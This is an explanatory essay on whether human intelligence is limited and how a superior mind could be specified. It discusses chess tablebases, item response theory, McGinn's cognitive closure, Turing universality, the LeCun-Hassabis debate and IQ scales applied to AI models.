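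For 17 years, people had an exact standard of success that nobody had met. They knew that an answer existed, because the setters had made the number by multiplying two primes, so the trouble lay with them and not with the task. Kant required only a consistent idea of success, and this standard goes further. It also avoids the problem with trisecting the angle, where nobody could have succeeded. In general, whenever an answer is easier to check than to find, we can specify a performance better than our own without being able to produce it.

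Some answers are hard even to check. If a grandmaster recommends a chess move in a complicated position, an ordinary player can't easily tell whether it is best. For positions with only a few pieces left, there is another way to set a standard. An *endgame tablebase* is a complete list of such positions, with the result of each if both sides play perfectly. A program builds it by working backwards:

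1. It generates every legal position with the chosen pieces and marks as lost those in which the player to move is already checkmated.
2. It marks as won every position from which the player to move can reach a lost position for the opponent.
3. It marks as lost every position in which all the player's legal moves lead to a won position for the opponent.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, keeping count of the moves, until it finds nothing new to mark. In the positions left over neither side can force a win, so they are draws.

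In the late 1970s, the computer scientist Ken Thompson used a table of this kind to test Walter Browne, a grandmaster and United States champion, in the queen against rook ending. Browne had 50 moves to win a position that perfect play wins in 31, and he failed. After studying the ending, he tried again and won on the fiftieth move. The table let us measure exactly how far a very strong human player fell short of perfect play, and how practice closed some of the gap. Seven-piece tablebases contain wins that take more than 500 moves, which hardly any human could find unaided.

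The table is a list rather than a superior player, and its contents follow from the rules of chess. Those positions were won or drawn before anyone compiled the list. In 1913, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo gave an argument which implies that every chess position has a definite result under perfect play, including the many that no table covers. "Perfect chess" is therefore a fully specified standard, whether or not any mind meets it.

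The method works only where rules or arithmetic settle what counts as success. Nobody has an equivalent of the table of perfect chess moves for politics or philosophy, and we can infer little about how far we fall short in those fields from our failings in chess endings.

### Placing people and questions on one scale

Failing at a task shows that we are bounded, but it doesn't show how far out of reach the task is. Item response theory seems to offer a way to measure this. It is a family of statistical models that place the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions on the same scale. In the simplest, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, the probability that a person answers a question correctly is

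P = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)),

where e is about 2.718. Only the difference between ability and difficulty matters. If they are equal, the person has an even chance. Each extra point of difficulty divides the odds of success by e, so three extra points divide them by about 20. The middle column of this table applies the formula to a person of ability 2.

| Difficulty of the question | Chance that a person of ability 2 succeeds | Chance that 1,000 such people all fail |
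| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50% | practically 0 |
| 5 | 4.7% | practically 0 |
| 8 | 0.25% | 8% |
| 11 | 0.012% | 88% |
| 14 | 0.0006% | over 99% |

In this model, a person with an ability of 8 would answer questions of difficulty 8 correctly half the time. That definition holds even if nobody has such an ability, so we can describe a mind six points above our test-taker without finding one. At first, this seems to be just what the standard argument requires.

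The difficulties have to come from somewhere, however, and in this model they come from people's answers. Suppose that 1,000 people of ability 2 attempt a question and all of them fail. The right-hand column gives the probability of this result for different difficulties. We can rule out a difficulty of 5. A difficulty of 8 is possible, 11 fits the result better, and 14 fits it better still. The usual method of estimation picks the difficulty that makes the observed answers most probable, but here every candidate loses to a higher one. The data give us a floor for the difficulty and no ceiling. (The same thing happens with a person who answers every question correctly, whose ability has a floor and no ceiling.)

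The scale has no data beyond the point where human success ends, which is a real difficulty for people who want to do without a higher mind and favours the standard argument. Test results alone cannot show whether a problem that nobody has solved is just beyond us or hopelessly beyond us. To place it on the scale in the ordinary way, we would need somebody or something that sometimes solves it, and that would be a mind, or at least a system, that surpasses ours.

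Researchers can partly get round this by giving people more time, or letting them work in teams, and seeing whether anyone then succeeds. They can also judge difficulty from the question itself, by using a written rubric or, for factoring, by counting digits. But to convert digits into points of ability, they have to assume that the pattern among solved problems continues among unsolved ones. This may be true, but they can't confirm it while those problems remain unsolved.

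This gives the standard argument only limited support. The claim that nobody in this group can answer the question is still meaningful, because we don't need to estimate the question's difficulty to see that they all failed. But without that estimate, we can't say how far short they fell. Anyone who claims that human intelligence falls *far* short of what some problem requires needs more evidence than a record of human failures.

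### Are the standards only our own?

So far the standards have come from arithmetic, the rules of a game, or an experimenter who knew the right answer. It is less obvious where the rules of good reasoning in general come from. In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?*, first published in 1981, the Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued that they come from us, and that experiments could therefore never show people to be irrational.

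Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people regularly break the textbook rules of logic and probability. In one of their problems, 85 per cent of the cabs in a city are green and 15 per cent are blue. A cab causes an accident at night, and a witness who identifies colours correctly 80 per cent of the time says it was blue. When asked how probable it is that the cab was blue, most people answer 80 per cent. The textbook answer is about 41 per cent. In 100 such accidents, the witness would correctly report 12 blue cabs and mistakenly report 17 green ones as blue, so only 12 of the 29 cabs reported as blue would be blue.

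Cohen argued, roughly, that we can justify a rule of reasoning only by appeal to our intuitions about which particular inferences are sound. A theory of good reasoning organizes these intuitions. A psychological theory of how people are able to reason has to rest on the same intuitions, much as a linguist's grammar rests on what native speakers find acceptable. The two theories must therefore agree, and people's underlying ability to reason cannot be at fault. When people make mistakes, the cause must be something like a lapse of memory or attention, a cognitive illusion or a lack of schooling. In other cases, Cohen thought, the experimenters had applied the wrong rule. He defended the people who answered 80 per cent, arguing that the proportion of green cabs in the city is little evidence about the particular cab in the accident.

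If human intuition is the final authority on reasoning, there is no higher standard that everyone could fail to meet. This is close to the standard argument, and to Feuerbach's view that a species cannot fall short by its own measure.

Behavioral and Brain Sciences (1981) printed the paper with 29 commentaries. In his, Kahneman jokingly complained that Cohen allowed for only two kinds of error, pardonable ones by the people in the experiments and unpardonable ones by the psychologists. The objection is serious because if every apparent failure of reasoning must be a slip, an illusion or the experimenter's mistake, no result could count against Cohen, and he has defined people as rational without testing whether they are.

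The philosopher Edward Stein objected to a different step in the argument in *Without Good Reason* (1996). He denied that a theory of how people ought to reason must agree with a theory of how they do reason. We base the first on people's untaught intuitions, but also on mathematics, science and philosophical argument, which may lead us to reject an intuition that nearly everyone has. The second still has to describe that intuition. The two theories can therefore differ, and we need experiments to find out whether they do.

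In a 2000 article, the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West pointed out that if errors of reasoning were chance lapses, a student's errors on one problem should not predict errors on another. They found that errors did predict one another, and that students with higher scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test, were more likely to give the textbook answer to most problems. This is evidence against lapses as a general explanation. On the cab problem, however, higher-scoring students were no more likely to give the textbook answer. Stanovich and West, who were more sympathetic to Cohen on this point than Kahneman had been, took such exceptions as a sign that the textbook rule might not suit the problem.

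This method has the same weakness as item response theory. Both use the abler people in a group to judge the others, so neither can detect an error that the ablest people also make.

I think it is a mistake to judge whether people can follow a rule by where the rule came from. People invented the rules of multiplication, but no one can multiply two 65-digit numbers in a few seconds. We can also fail by our own standards in ordinary reasoning. Dawes (2000), in *A theory of irrationality as a "reasonable" response to an incomplete specification*, observes that people are rather good at recognising which conclusions are justified but much worse at producing them.

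Intuition is not always the final authority either. If cabs of both colours are equally likely to cause accidents, someone who bets on many such cases as though the witness were right 80 per cent of the time will lose money. Cohen could fairly answer that the problem does not say the colours are equally dangerous. But that is a disagreement about what the question means, and once we have settled it, we can tell from the outcomes who is right.

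Even if Cohen were right about all this, he would have shown only that people have the correct rules of reasoning. He explains their mistakes by appealing to the limits of memory and attention, so he assumes that people are limited.

### The best that a limited mind can do

From the 1950s onwards, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon objected to another part of the textbook standard, the idea common among economists that a rational person considers every option and picks the best. Simon thought that nobody could do this, and that it was a poor standard for creatures with little time and limited ability to calculate. He proposed a theory of *bounded rationality*, in which people search until they find something good enough and then stop. For example, someone selling a house may set a minimum price and accept the first offer that meets it, because waiting for the best possible offer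 could take too long.

Simple arithmetic shows how tight some of these bounds are. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) calculates that a person who reads two books a week from age 8 to 78 will finish 7,280. Anyone who wants to read well therefore has to choose among books without having read them all.

Resource-rational analysis makes Simon's idea more exact by defining the best way of thinking as the one that gives the best results on average, after subtracting the time and effort spent thinking. Suppose that choosing correctly between two options is worth £10 and that each minute of thought costs £1.50. A guess is right half the time, so it is worth £5 on average. One minute of thought raises the chance of being right to 75 per cent and yields £7.50 less £1.50, or £6. Two minutes raise it to 85 per cent and yield £5.50, and three minutes raise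 it to 90 per cent and yield £4.50. The best policy is therefore to think for one minute, even though the choice will be wrong a quarter of the time.

With these invented numbers, we can separate two things that people tend to confuse when they use the word "limited". A person who thinks for three minutes earns £1.50 less than she could have earned with the mind she has. She could correct that shortfall, and it is close to what "deficient" means. But even the best policy earns £4 less than instant and infallible thought would. She loses that £4 because her mind is bounded, and we calculated the loss without observing an unbounded mind.

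The method's weak point is the choice of constraints. If a researcher can add constraints freely, almost any foolish decision will come out as the best the person could do. The constraints have to come from independent measurements, such as memory span or speed, and as SF showed, these can change with training.

Some researchers go further and think the constraints are good for us. Aenugu (2026), in *Mathematics for and by human cognition*, argues that mathematicians invent powerful ideas partly because their memories are small and long calculations bore them. John Napier, who published the first tables of logarithms in 1614, complained of the tedium of long multiplications and divisions, which logarithms replace with addition and subtraction. Aenugu also makes a more general argument about search. Someone who can compare only ten concepts at a time, and is looking for one among a million,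 does well to sort them into groups of ten, groups of groups, and so on. Six levels are enough, so the search takes at most about 60 comparisons instead of a million.

This plausibly explains why people look for such devices, but it does not follow that a larger memory would be a disadvantage. A mind that could compare a thousand concepts at a time could still sort them into groups of ten, and Napier's tables would have saved work for a faster calculator too.

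## Is human thought limited in kind, or only in speed and memory?

With enough time and paper, people can overcome many of the limits that psychologists have measured. A patient person can multiply even 65-digit numbers, for example. Some philosophers think there are also concepts or theories that a human mind can't form, however much time and paper it has. Others think that another mind could surpass ours only by working faster or remembering more, which would mean that no mind could surpass ours in the way that ours surpasses an ant's.

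### Concepts a mind cannot form

McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989) makes the best-known case for a limit in kind. He calls a type of mind *cognitively closed* to any property or theory that its methods of forming concepts could never let it grasp. Monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, but electrons still exist.

McGinn illustrates what closure might be like from the inside by describing a mind that can only copy its ideas from what it perceives, as David Hume thought human minds do. Such a mind could never form the concept of an atom. It might still notice that a gas in a sealed container exerts more pressure when it is hotter, and wonder why. It would never find the answer, because the answer involves things too small to see.

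McGinn thinks people are in this position with consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain explains how it produces experiences, and asks how we could form a concept of that property. Introspection shows us our experiences but not how they depend on the brain. When we examine the brain, we perceive only things laid out in space, and McGinn thinks no arrangement of such things could let us understand how a brain is conscious. Scientists do form concepts of things they can't perceive, such as molecules, but only to explain what they have observed, and explaining observations of brain tissue requires only more physical concepts. McGinn concludes that we can't form the concept in any of these ways.

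This argument doesn't depend on the existence of a higher mind. McGinn distinguishes problems that some minds can't solve but others could from problems that no possible mind could solve, and he would not be surprised if consciousness were of the second kind. He adds that even much greater general intelligence would not help our descendants if they still formed their concepts from perception and introspection. In this report's terms, he holds that we are bounded but leaves open whether any mind surpasses ours.

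But the argument depends on its claims about what we can't imagine. McGinn asks readers to think of a perceptible property of the brain that would remove the mystery, and predicts that they will fail. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, objects that this prediction is an intuition rather than an argument, and that it fits badly with intellectual history. John Locke, one of McGinn's own examples, illustrates the second objection. Locke thought the true science of matter would always be beyond us because our ideas of matter come from our senses, and McGinn concedes that Locke now seems to have been wrong.

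The philosopher Jerry Fodor had already proposed a more general version in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He called a mind "epistemically bounded" if its structure prevents it from entertaining some hypotheses, which may include true ones. Any mind with built-in structure is probably bounded in this way, since the structure that makes some ideas easy to reach will make others hard or impossible. This is plausible, but we can't infer from it which truths we miss, or whether we miss any that matter.

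Fodor was less happy with McGinn's use of the idea. In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, his review of McGinn's book on consciousness for the London Review of Books, he asked how having no explanation of consciousness differs from having one that only God can understand. He thought that our only substantive notion of explanation is explanation *for us*. This resembles the standard argument. McGinn can answer that lightning has an explanation even though monkeys don't have one for it.

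### Rats in a prime-number maze

The linguist Noam Chomsky, on whom both Fodor and McGinn draw, divides the questions we can't yet answer into *problems*, which human minds are equipped to solve, and *mysteries*, which they are not. He often illustrates this with rats in a maze. According to the blog post *Cognitive Capacity*, rats can learn to run very complicated mazes, but not one that requires a right turn at every prime-numbered branch (the second, third, fifth, seventh and so on). Practice doesn't help, because a rat has no concept of a prime number. Humans are mammals too, so Chomsky expects that some questions are beyond us in the same way.

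The analogy with other animals gives some reason to expect that human thought is limited in kind. Every other animal we know of seems to have such limits, and human brains evolved from the brains of animals like these. It would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had removed all such limits in humans.

We know that the rat fails because of its own limits, since we understand primes and can run the maze ourselves, but nobody can check human failures from outside in this way. When people fail to solve a problem for centuries, it may be a mystery in Chomsky's sense, it may need one more idea, or it may have no solution. The analogy therefore supports the claim that we have *some* limits in kind much better than it supports any particular example.

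Unlike people, rats can't keep a tally of the branches they have passed in a maze or read what their predecessors found out. Most people would not have discovered prime numbers by themselves either. They learned about them at school, because someone invented the concept thousands of years ago and others wrote it down. The gap between a rat and a single untaught human is therefore smaller than it looks, but the gap between a rat and humanity with its libraries is so large that it's hard to know what a rat's failures tell us about ours.

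Chomsky also gives a historical example in *The Mysteries of Nature* (2009), whose title comes from Hume's remarks on Isaac Newton. Hume thought Newton had revealed some of nature's mysteries while showing the imperfections of the "mechanical philosophy", which explained everything by bodies pushing on each other. Newton thought it absurd that bodies could act on each other across empty space. He never found a mechanism that would remove the absurdity, though he looked for one for the rest of his life, according to an essay on Chomsky's website, chomsky.info. On Chomsky's reading, later physicists got used to this mystery without solving it.

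The same history can support the opposite view. Newton could not make sense of gravity, but he could write down the law it follows and calculate the orbits of the planets. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), by Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry, argues that McGinn confuses grasping an answer intuitively with being able to represent it correctly. People may be able to represent an answer they can't grasp intuitively, as physicists do with quantum mechanics. McGinn's evidence is that every proposed explanation of consciousness *feels* inadequate. Even if the correct theory felt inadequate too, someone might still write it down and test it.

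### People who stay nine years old

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined people with a permanent mental age of nine, who could never understand Maxwell's equations, the laws of electricity and magnetism. If one of them suspected that there were truths none of them could ever understand, he would be right, even if no cleverer people existed to tell him so. Nagel thought we might be in the same position.

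The nine-year-olds are a better analogy than the rat because they have language and can say that they suspect they are limited. Contrary to the standard argument, they can say so without having met a physicist.

It's less clear that the nine-year-olds' limit would be one of kind. A reader who wrote to AskPhilosophers, a website where philosophers answer questions from the public, suggested that nine-year-olds fail to understand Maxwell's equations only because they have not had enough time and information. Nagel stipulates that someone who kept a nine-year-old's brain for ever and went on learning would still fail, but the case for a limit of kind then rests mostly on that stipulation.

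Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, describes a child who knows the rules of chess and watches a game in which one player resigns. The players demonstrate on the board that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves, but the child can't follow, and tests show that the child never will except in simple positions. The child has every concept the explanation uses, such as king, move and checkmate. So a mind can have all the concepts it needs for a truth and still not understand it.

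Suppose, however, that we give this child a notebook. To confirm a checkmate in four, the child only has to write down one move for the attacker in each position and every legal reply for the defender. The defender replies three times, so with about 30 legal replies each time, there are 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000 lines to check. At a minute per line, that takes 450 hours. A very patient child could do it and would then *know* that the checkmate was there, but might not *understand* it as the players do when they see it at a glance. Much of the disagreement about limits in kind is about whether understanding is anything more than doing this sort of checking quickly.

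### Truths that nobody could translate

Nagel was arguing against philosophers who held that nothing real could be permanently beyond human thought, and he counted Donald Davidson among them. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), Davidson attacked the idea that other beings might have a wholly different set of concepts from ours. He argued that they would need a language whose sentences were "largely true but not translatable" into our own, and that we can't make sense of that description.

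Davidson's reason came from the logician Alfred Tarski. A theory of truth for German has to imply, for example, that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. Here "snow is white" is the English translation of the German sentence. Davidson concluded that we understand what it is for a sentence in another language to be true only through our ability to translate it. If the beings' sentences can't be translated at all, we have no reason to call them true, and perhaps no reason to think that the beings are speaking.

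If Davidson is right, the claim that some truths can't be expressed in any human language is unintelligible, which would greatly strengthen the standard argument. His case against a *wholly* alien conceptual scheme is fairly strong, because noises that we couldn't connect with anything would give us no evidence of thought, let alone of superior thought.

Davidson denied that conceptual schemes could differ even in part, and Nagel's example counts against this. The nine-year-olds could translate most of what a physicist says about tables, weather and radios, but not the equations. They would also see that people who use the equations can build radios, which would give them good evidence that the part they can't translate is true. We could have the same kind of evidence about a being whose ordinary talk we followed and whose machines worked.

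Edward defends Davidson differently, arguing that even if every truth can be translated into English, it doesn't follow that English speakers can understand the translation, just as the child can't understand an explanation in familiar chess terms. On this reading, Davidson could accept that we can't understand some truths, but then his argument no longer supports the view that human thought is unlimited.

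### Dennett on being baffled

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought McGinn's animals were the wrong examples. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), he pointed out that a monkey can't understand questions about electrons, let alone the answers, so it isn't baffled. We understand the questions about consciousness and free will well enough to be baffled by them. Dennett asked for a clear case of an animal or person who is baffled by a question but could not be enlightened by the true answer. Until someone produces one, he thought, there is no evidence that humans are cognitively closed to anything.

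McGinn had tried to meet this demand in advance. He described a mind that can only copy its perceptions, which is puzzled by gases but could never understand the answer. That mind is imaginary. He also suggested that children are often in this position "at least for a while", conceding that they grow out of it. Edward's chess-playing child fits Dennett's description exactly, since he asks why the player resigned, hears the true answer and remains baffled. That child is also invented, but most people have met somebody like him or were once like him themselves.

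Dennett's other argument uses Chomsky's own linguistics against him. Chomsky taught that anyone who knows a language can in principle understand an unlimited number of sentences. Dennett reasoned that one of all the possible books of short, grammatical English sentences contains the best possible explanation of consciousness. If we can understand each sentence in that book, he asked, why couldn't we understand the book?

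Dennett's argument depends heavily on the phrase "in principle." "The mouse the cat the dog chased caught escaped" is grammatical and has only nine words, but most readers need a second attempt to understand it. Readers can also understand every sentence in a book without understanding the book, as many students find with Hegel. Still, a reader can overcome this sort of difficulty with notes and rereading, so it is at least partly a limit on memory. Dennett's argument doesn't show that people could understand everything, but anyone who thinks they couldn't has to explain where in the book understanding would fail, and why.

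### Turing machines and universal explainers

The most ambitious argument against limits in kind starts from the theory of computation. In 1936, the mathematician Alan Turing set out to define exactly what it means to calculate by following rules. He took as his model a clerk working on squared paper and reduced the work to its essentials. A *Turing machine* has a tape divided into squares, a device that reads one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. For each combination of state and symbol, a table of rules specifies which symbol the machine writes, whether it moves one square left or right, and whether it enters a new state or stops.

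For example, this machine adds one to a binary number, starting at the rightmost digit:

1. If the digit is 1, write 0, move one square to the left and repeat.
2. If the digit is 0, or the square is blank, write 1 and stop.

Given 1011 (eleven), it changes the last two 1s to 0s and the 0 before them to 1, and leaves 1100 (twelve).

Turing then showed that a single machine can do the work of all the others. Someone writes another machine's table of rules on its tape, and the machine looks up each rule and carries it out. This ability is called *universality*. Ordinary computers have it, except that their memory is finite, which is why the same laptop can play chess and do accounts. People have it too if they have enough paper, because anyone who can follow the rules above can follow a longer list. There are problems that no possible computer can solve, but a person with a pencil and enough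 paper could work out anything a computer can, given unlimited time.

The physicist David Deutsch builds on this in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can in principle understand anything that any being can. He argues, roughly, that another being's brain could differ from ours in speed and memory, and that we can make up for both with computers. If the being has better ideas or ways of thinking, those are like programs, and we can learn them. He thinks that anyone who still insists that some explanations are beyond us is in effect appealing to the supernatural.

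The weak point is the assumption that anyone who can carry out a computation can understand it. The philosopher John Searle made this objection famous in 1980 by imagining a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding the language. A person who worked through an alien physicist's thinking on paper, one symbol at a time, might likewise write down the right answer without knowing what it meant.

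Deutsch claims that we could understand aliens by coming to think as they do, not by copying out their thoughts, but universality doesn't establish this. A laptop can run any chess program, but that doesn't make the weak program it is running now any stronger, and that program can't turn itself into a better one. Mathematicians have also proved that some very simple systems are universal, such as the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. The grid will carry out any computation if someone first arranges the cells correctly, but it doesn't produce explanations on its own.

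Deutsch is right about people only if two things are true. The brain must be able to run whatever program amounts to understanding a given theory, and human learning must be able to get us from the programs we have to that one. Turing's result makes the first fairly plausible, if thinking is a kind of computation and we ignore the brain's finite memory. McGinn denies the second, and no theorem settles it. Deutsch can point out that people who evolved as hunters and gatherers now understand a good deal about stars and atoms, which Locke did not expect.

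### A thousand years for one move

Even where universality removes a limit in principle, it may make no practical difference. Anyone who can follow instructions could in principle play chess as well as Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, by following the same rules on paper. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second and had about three minutes for a typical move, enough for about 36 billion positions. At one position per second, without sleeping, a person would need more than 1,100 years for a single move, and one second is far too little time to work through a position with a pencil.

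The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that philosophers should take very large differences in speed and memory more seriously. Complexity theory is the study of how much time and memory problems require, and Aaronson thinks the gaps it studies are large enough to treat as differences in kind. He compares them to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. Smaller differences, such as whether a calculation takes ten seconds or twenty, are a matter for engineers.

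Complexity theorists pay most attention to how the work grows as a problem gets bigger. Suppose you have a pile of stones and want to find two that weigh the same. Comparing every stone with every other takes fewer steps than the number of stones squared. Now suppose you want to find a group that weighs exactly one tonne in total. If you try every possible group, each extra stone doubles the work. At one step per second, the two searches take the following times.

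| Number of stones | Steps equal to the number squared | Steps that double with each stone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | under 2 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 30 | 15 minutes | 34 years |
| 50 | 42 minutes | 36 million years |
| 100 | under 3 hours | 40,000 billion billion years |

With 50 stones, a person can finish the first task in a morning, but to finish the second today, she would have had to start more than 30 million years before humans existed. The second task isn't hard to understand, so she would fail only because she is too slow, yet she would fail as completely as the rat does in its maze.

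The table also implies that a mind a thousand times as fast as ours, working through groups of stones in the same way, could deal with only about ten more stones in the same time. On tasks like this, extra speed helps very little, and the big gains come from finding a better method. Finding methods is much closer than following them to what people ordinarily mean by intelligence, but universality guarantees only that we can follow a method once we have it.

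### LeCun and Hassabis

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports a public argument in December 2025 between two prominent AI researchers about whether human intelligence is general. LeCun, a Turing Prize winner, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and our impression that it is general is "simply an illusion". As an example, he said that humans are terrible at chess because they lack the speed and memory to explore the tree of possible moves.

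Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and its chief executive at the time, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns, but argued that "in the Turing Machine sense" a general system can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described human brains and the large models behind modern AI as approximately Turing machines. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

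LeCun and Hassabis disagree less than their tone suggests. LeCun himself explains our weakness at chess by limits on speed and memory, and Hassabis's claim holds only if we ignore those limits. Deep Blue's thousand-year move fits both descriptions. They actually disagree about which description deserves the word "general".

Hassabis does make one substantive claim, though, when he moves without comment from what a Turing machine can *compute* to what a brain can *learn*. A Turing machine is given the rules for what it computes, but a learner has to find the rules from examples. A learner searching blindly through programs 30 binary digits long would have about a billion to try, and each extra digit would double that number. To succeed in reasonable time, a learner must have some way of favouring the right programs, so LeCun's point about specialisation applies again here.

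### The case against human generality

LeCun and three co-authors set out his side at greater length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that people call human intelligence general for two reasons. One is that an educated adult can do a wide range of things, such as planning, moving around and thinking abstractly. The other is that humans can train for "any" task, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. Both reasons are circular, they say, because we drew up the list of tasks from the things that humans do.

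Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player in history. They argue that he is good at chess only by human standards, because computers play far better and it isn't even difficult to write a program that does. This reverses the argument from the lack of a higher standard, since chess programs supplied one and gave a clear meaning to a claim that had seemed absurd. But "good at chess" is a relative term, like "tall". Carlsen is good compared with people and bad compared with programs, and neither comparison is the objective one. An objective measure would require something like perfect play, and the programs may fall short of that too.

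Goldfeder and colleagues also mention echolocation, which bats do far better than people. But some blind people learn to find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, so the human range of tasks is not quite fixed. The paper's evolutionary argument has a similar weakness. Goldfeder and colleagues explain human abilities as adaptations to survival in the physical world, and infer that we adapt well only to tasks of that kind. But people can learn to play the piano, and as the neurologist Steven Novella notes in NeuroLogica Blog's *Peak Intelligence* (2019), our hands did not evolve to do that.

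In reply to Hassabis, Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that brains are approximately Turing-complete. They say that even if brains were, finite memory, time and attention would still limit people to a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They add that we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots.

The claim about the tiny sliver is true, as a small calculation shows. Consider rules that take ten yes-or-no facts and give a yes-or-no answer. The facts can be combined in 1,024 ways, and a rule can assign either answer to each combination, so there are 2^1,024 possible rules, which is more than 10^308. Nearly all of them have no description much shorter than a complete list of their 1,024 answers. With 100 facts, the list would have about 10^30 entries, far more than all the world's computers can store.

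But this limit applies to every finite mind. A being a million times as capable as we are would also handle a vanishingly small share of these rules, so we can't learn anything about human intelligence in particular from the calculation. Nearly all of the rules are patternless lists that nobody has any reason to learn.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem shows

Goldfeder and colleagues base much of their argument on the *no-free-lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert and William Macready published for search methods in 1997. Wolpert had already proved a similar result for learning. Roughly, every method does equally well on cases it has not yet seen if we average over all possible problems and count each equally.

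For example, a box has three buttons, each of which lights either a red lamp or a green one, so there are eight ways to wire it. A learner presses the first two buttons and then has to predict the third. The eight wirings form four pairs, and the two wirings in each pair differ only in the third button. Whatever the learner predicts, it will be right about one wiring in each pair and wrong about the other, so it scores four out of eight. This holds whether the learner expects the pattern to continue, expects it to reverse, or always says "red".

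It follows that no learner can do well at everything, and that any learner who does better than chance has assumptions that suit the problems it meets. Goldfeder and colleagues use this to argue against definitions of AGI that cover anything computable. The argument works against the idea of a mind that excels at every conceivable task.

The no free lunch theorem is much weaker as an argument about human beings, because it averages over all possible worlds and we live in only one. In our world, nearby places tend to have similar weather, objects persist when we look away, and the laws of nature stay the same from day to day. Someone who expects patterns to continue will therefore do better in physics, farming and chess than someone who expects them to reverse. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved in 2001 that the theorem holds for a set of problems only if shuffling the answers among the cases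 always gives another problem in the set. The problems we meet don't satisfy this condition. For example, shuffling a year's daily temperatures could put a frost between two hot days in July, a pattern we don't see in real weather.

The theorem is therefore compatible with a mind that learns well across every problem our world contains, and with another mind that does better than it on all of them. It does not show that people are narrow specialists, or that anything surpasses them. It also doesn't support Deutsch, because it leaves open whether the assumptions built into human minds suit the whole of our world or only the parts in which our ancestors lived. Quantum mechanics conflicts with many of our assumptions about objects, which is some evidence that our assumptions don't suit the whole world. But physicists worked it out anyway, and this is some evidence that we can get past those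 assumptions.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue from limited resources. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the amount for each approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do better at them. This assumes that the tasks have little in common, but a child who learns to multiply does not have to learn it again for carpentry, cooking and physics. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure, but warn that it can hurt when they compete. Their best example is AlphaFold, a program that greatly improved predictions of how proteins fold because its designers built it for that one purpose. They recommend separate AIs for tasks as different as folding proteins and folding laundry.

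### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI as a goal with *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. A system has it if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly the system learns new skills. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence, but they reject his use of humans as the benchmark.

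An intelligence higher than ours can be described as one that would learn what we learn, but faster and further. This is more useful than describing it as "a mind without limits", because learning speed is a quantity on which we could compare people with machines. It also makes the difference between us and the higher mind largely one of degree.

Only the clause about tasks outside the human range could involve a limit in kind. The paper's examples include statistical inference with very many variables and the modelling of complex mechanisms. People fail at these mainly because there is too much to keep track of, and those who write the programs usually understand what they are for. None of the examples is a theory that humans could not understand if someone explained it. The paper also leaves "useful" undefined, and suggests economic value or social agreement as possible tests. Either test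 would exclude a truth no human could grasp, unless it had effects we could recognise and want.

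## Can all minds be placed on one scale of intelligence?

People who think another mind could be far more intelligent than ours often picture intelligence as a ladder, with ants near the bottom, humans higher up and room above us. Intelligence tests seem to support this picture, because they give each person a single number. If that scale continued past the cleverest human, it would provide the higher standard that the standard argument requires.

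### Why "IQ 1,000" means nothing

An IQ score gives a person's position relative to other people. The test publisher ranks the results of a large sample and turns each rank into a number, so that the scores form a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15. Someone who does better than 98 per cent of the sample gets about 130.

By this rule, the cleverest of the eight billion people alive would have an IQ of about 195. One person in 76 billion would have an IQ of 200, and one in about 10^784 would have an IQ of 1,000, which is 60 standard deviations above the average. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms, so no population could ever be large enough to include someone of that rank. "IQ 1,000" therefore doesn't describe any mind, let alone one that exceeds ours by a known amount.

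Real tests stop much earlier, because a sample of a few thousand people contains hardly anyone above 150. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) gave parts of a standard adult IQ test to six AI models from about 2024. Three of the models scored 150 for working memory, the highest score available, so the test could not measure any ability beyond that. One of the three, GPT-4 Turbo, also scored 136 for verbal comprehension and 50 for reasoning about pictures, lower than 99.9 per cent of people. Its average was 112, which would be the score of a fairly bright person, but no such person has abilities this uneven.

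### The general factor

Combining a person's test results into one number makes sense only because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported this pattern in 1904 and explained it by a general factor, a common component in all the scores. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), this factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in scores between people.

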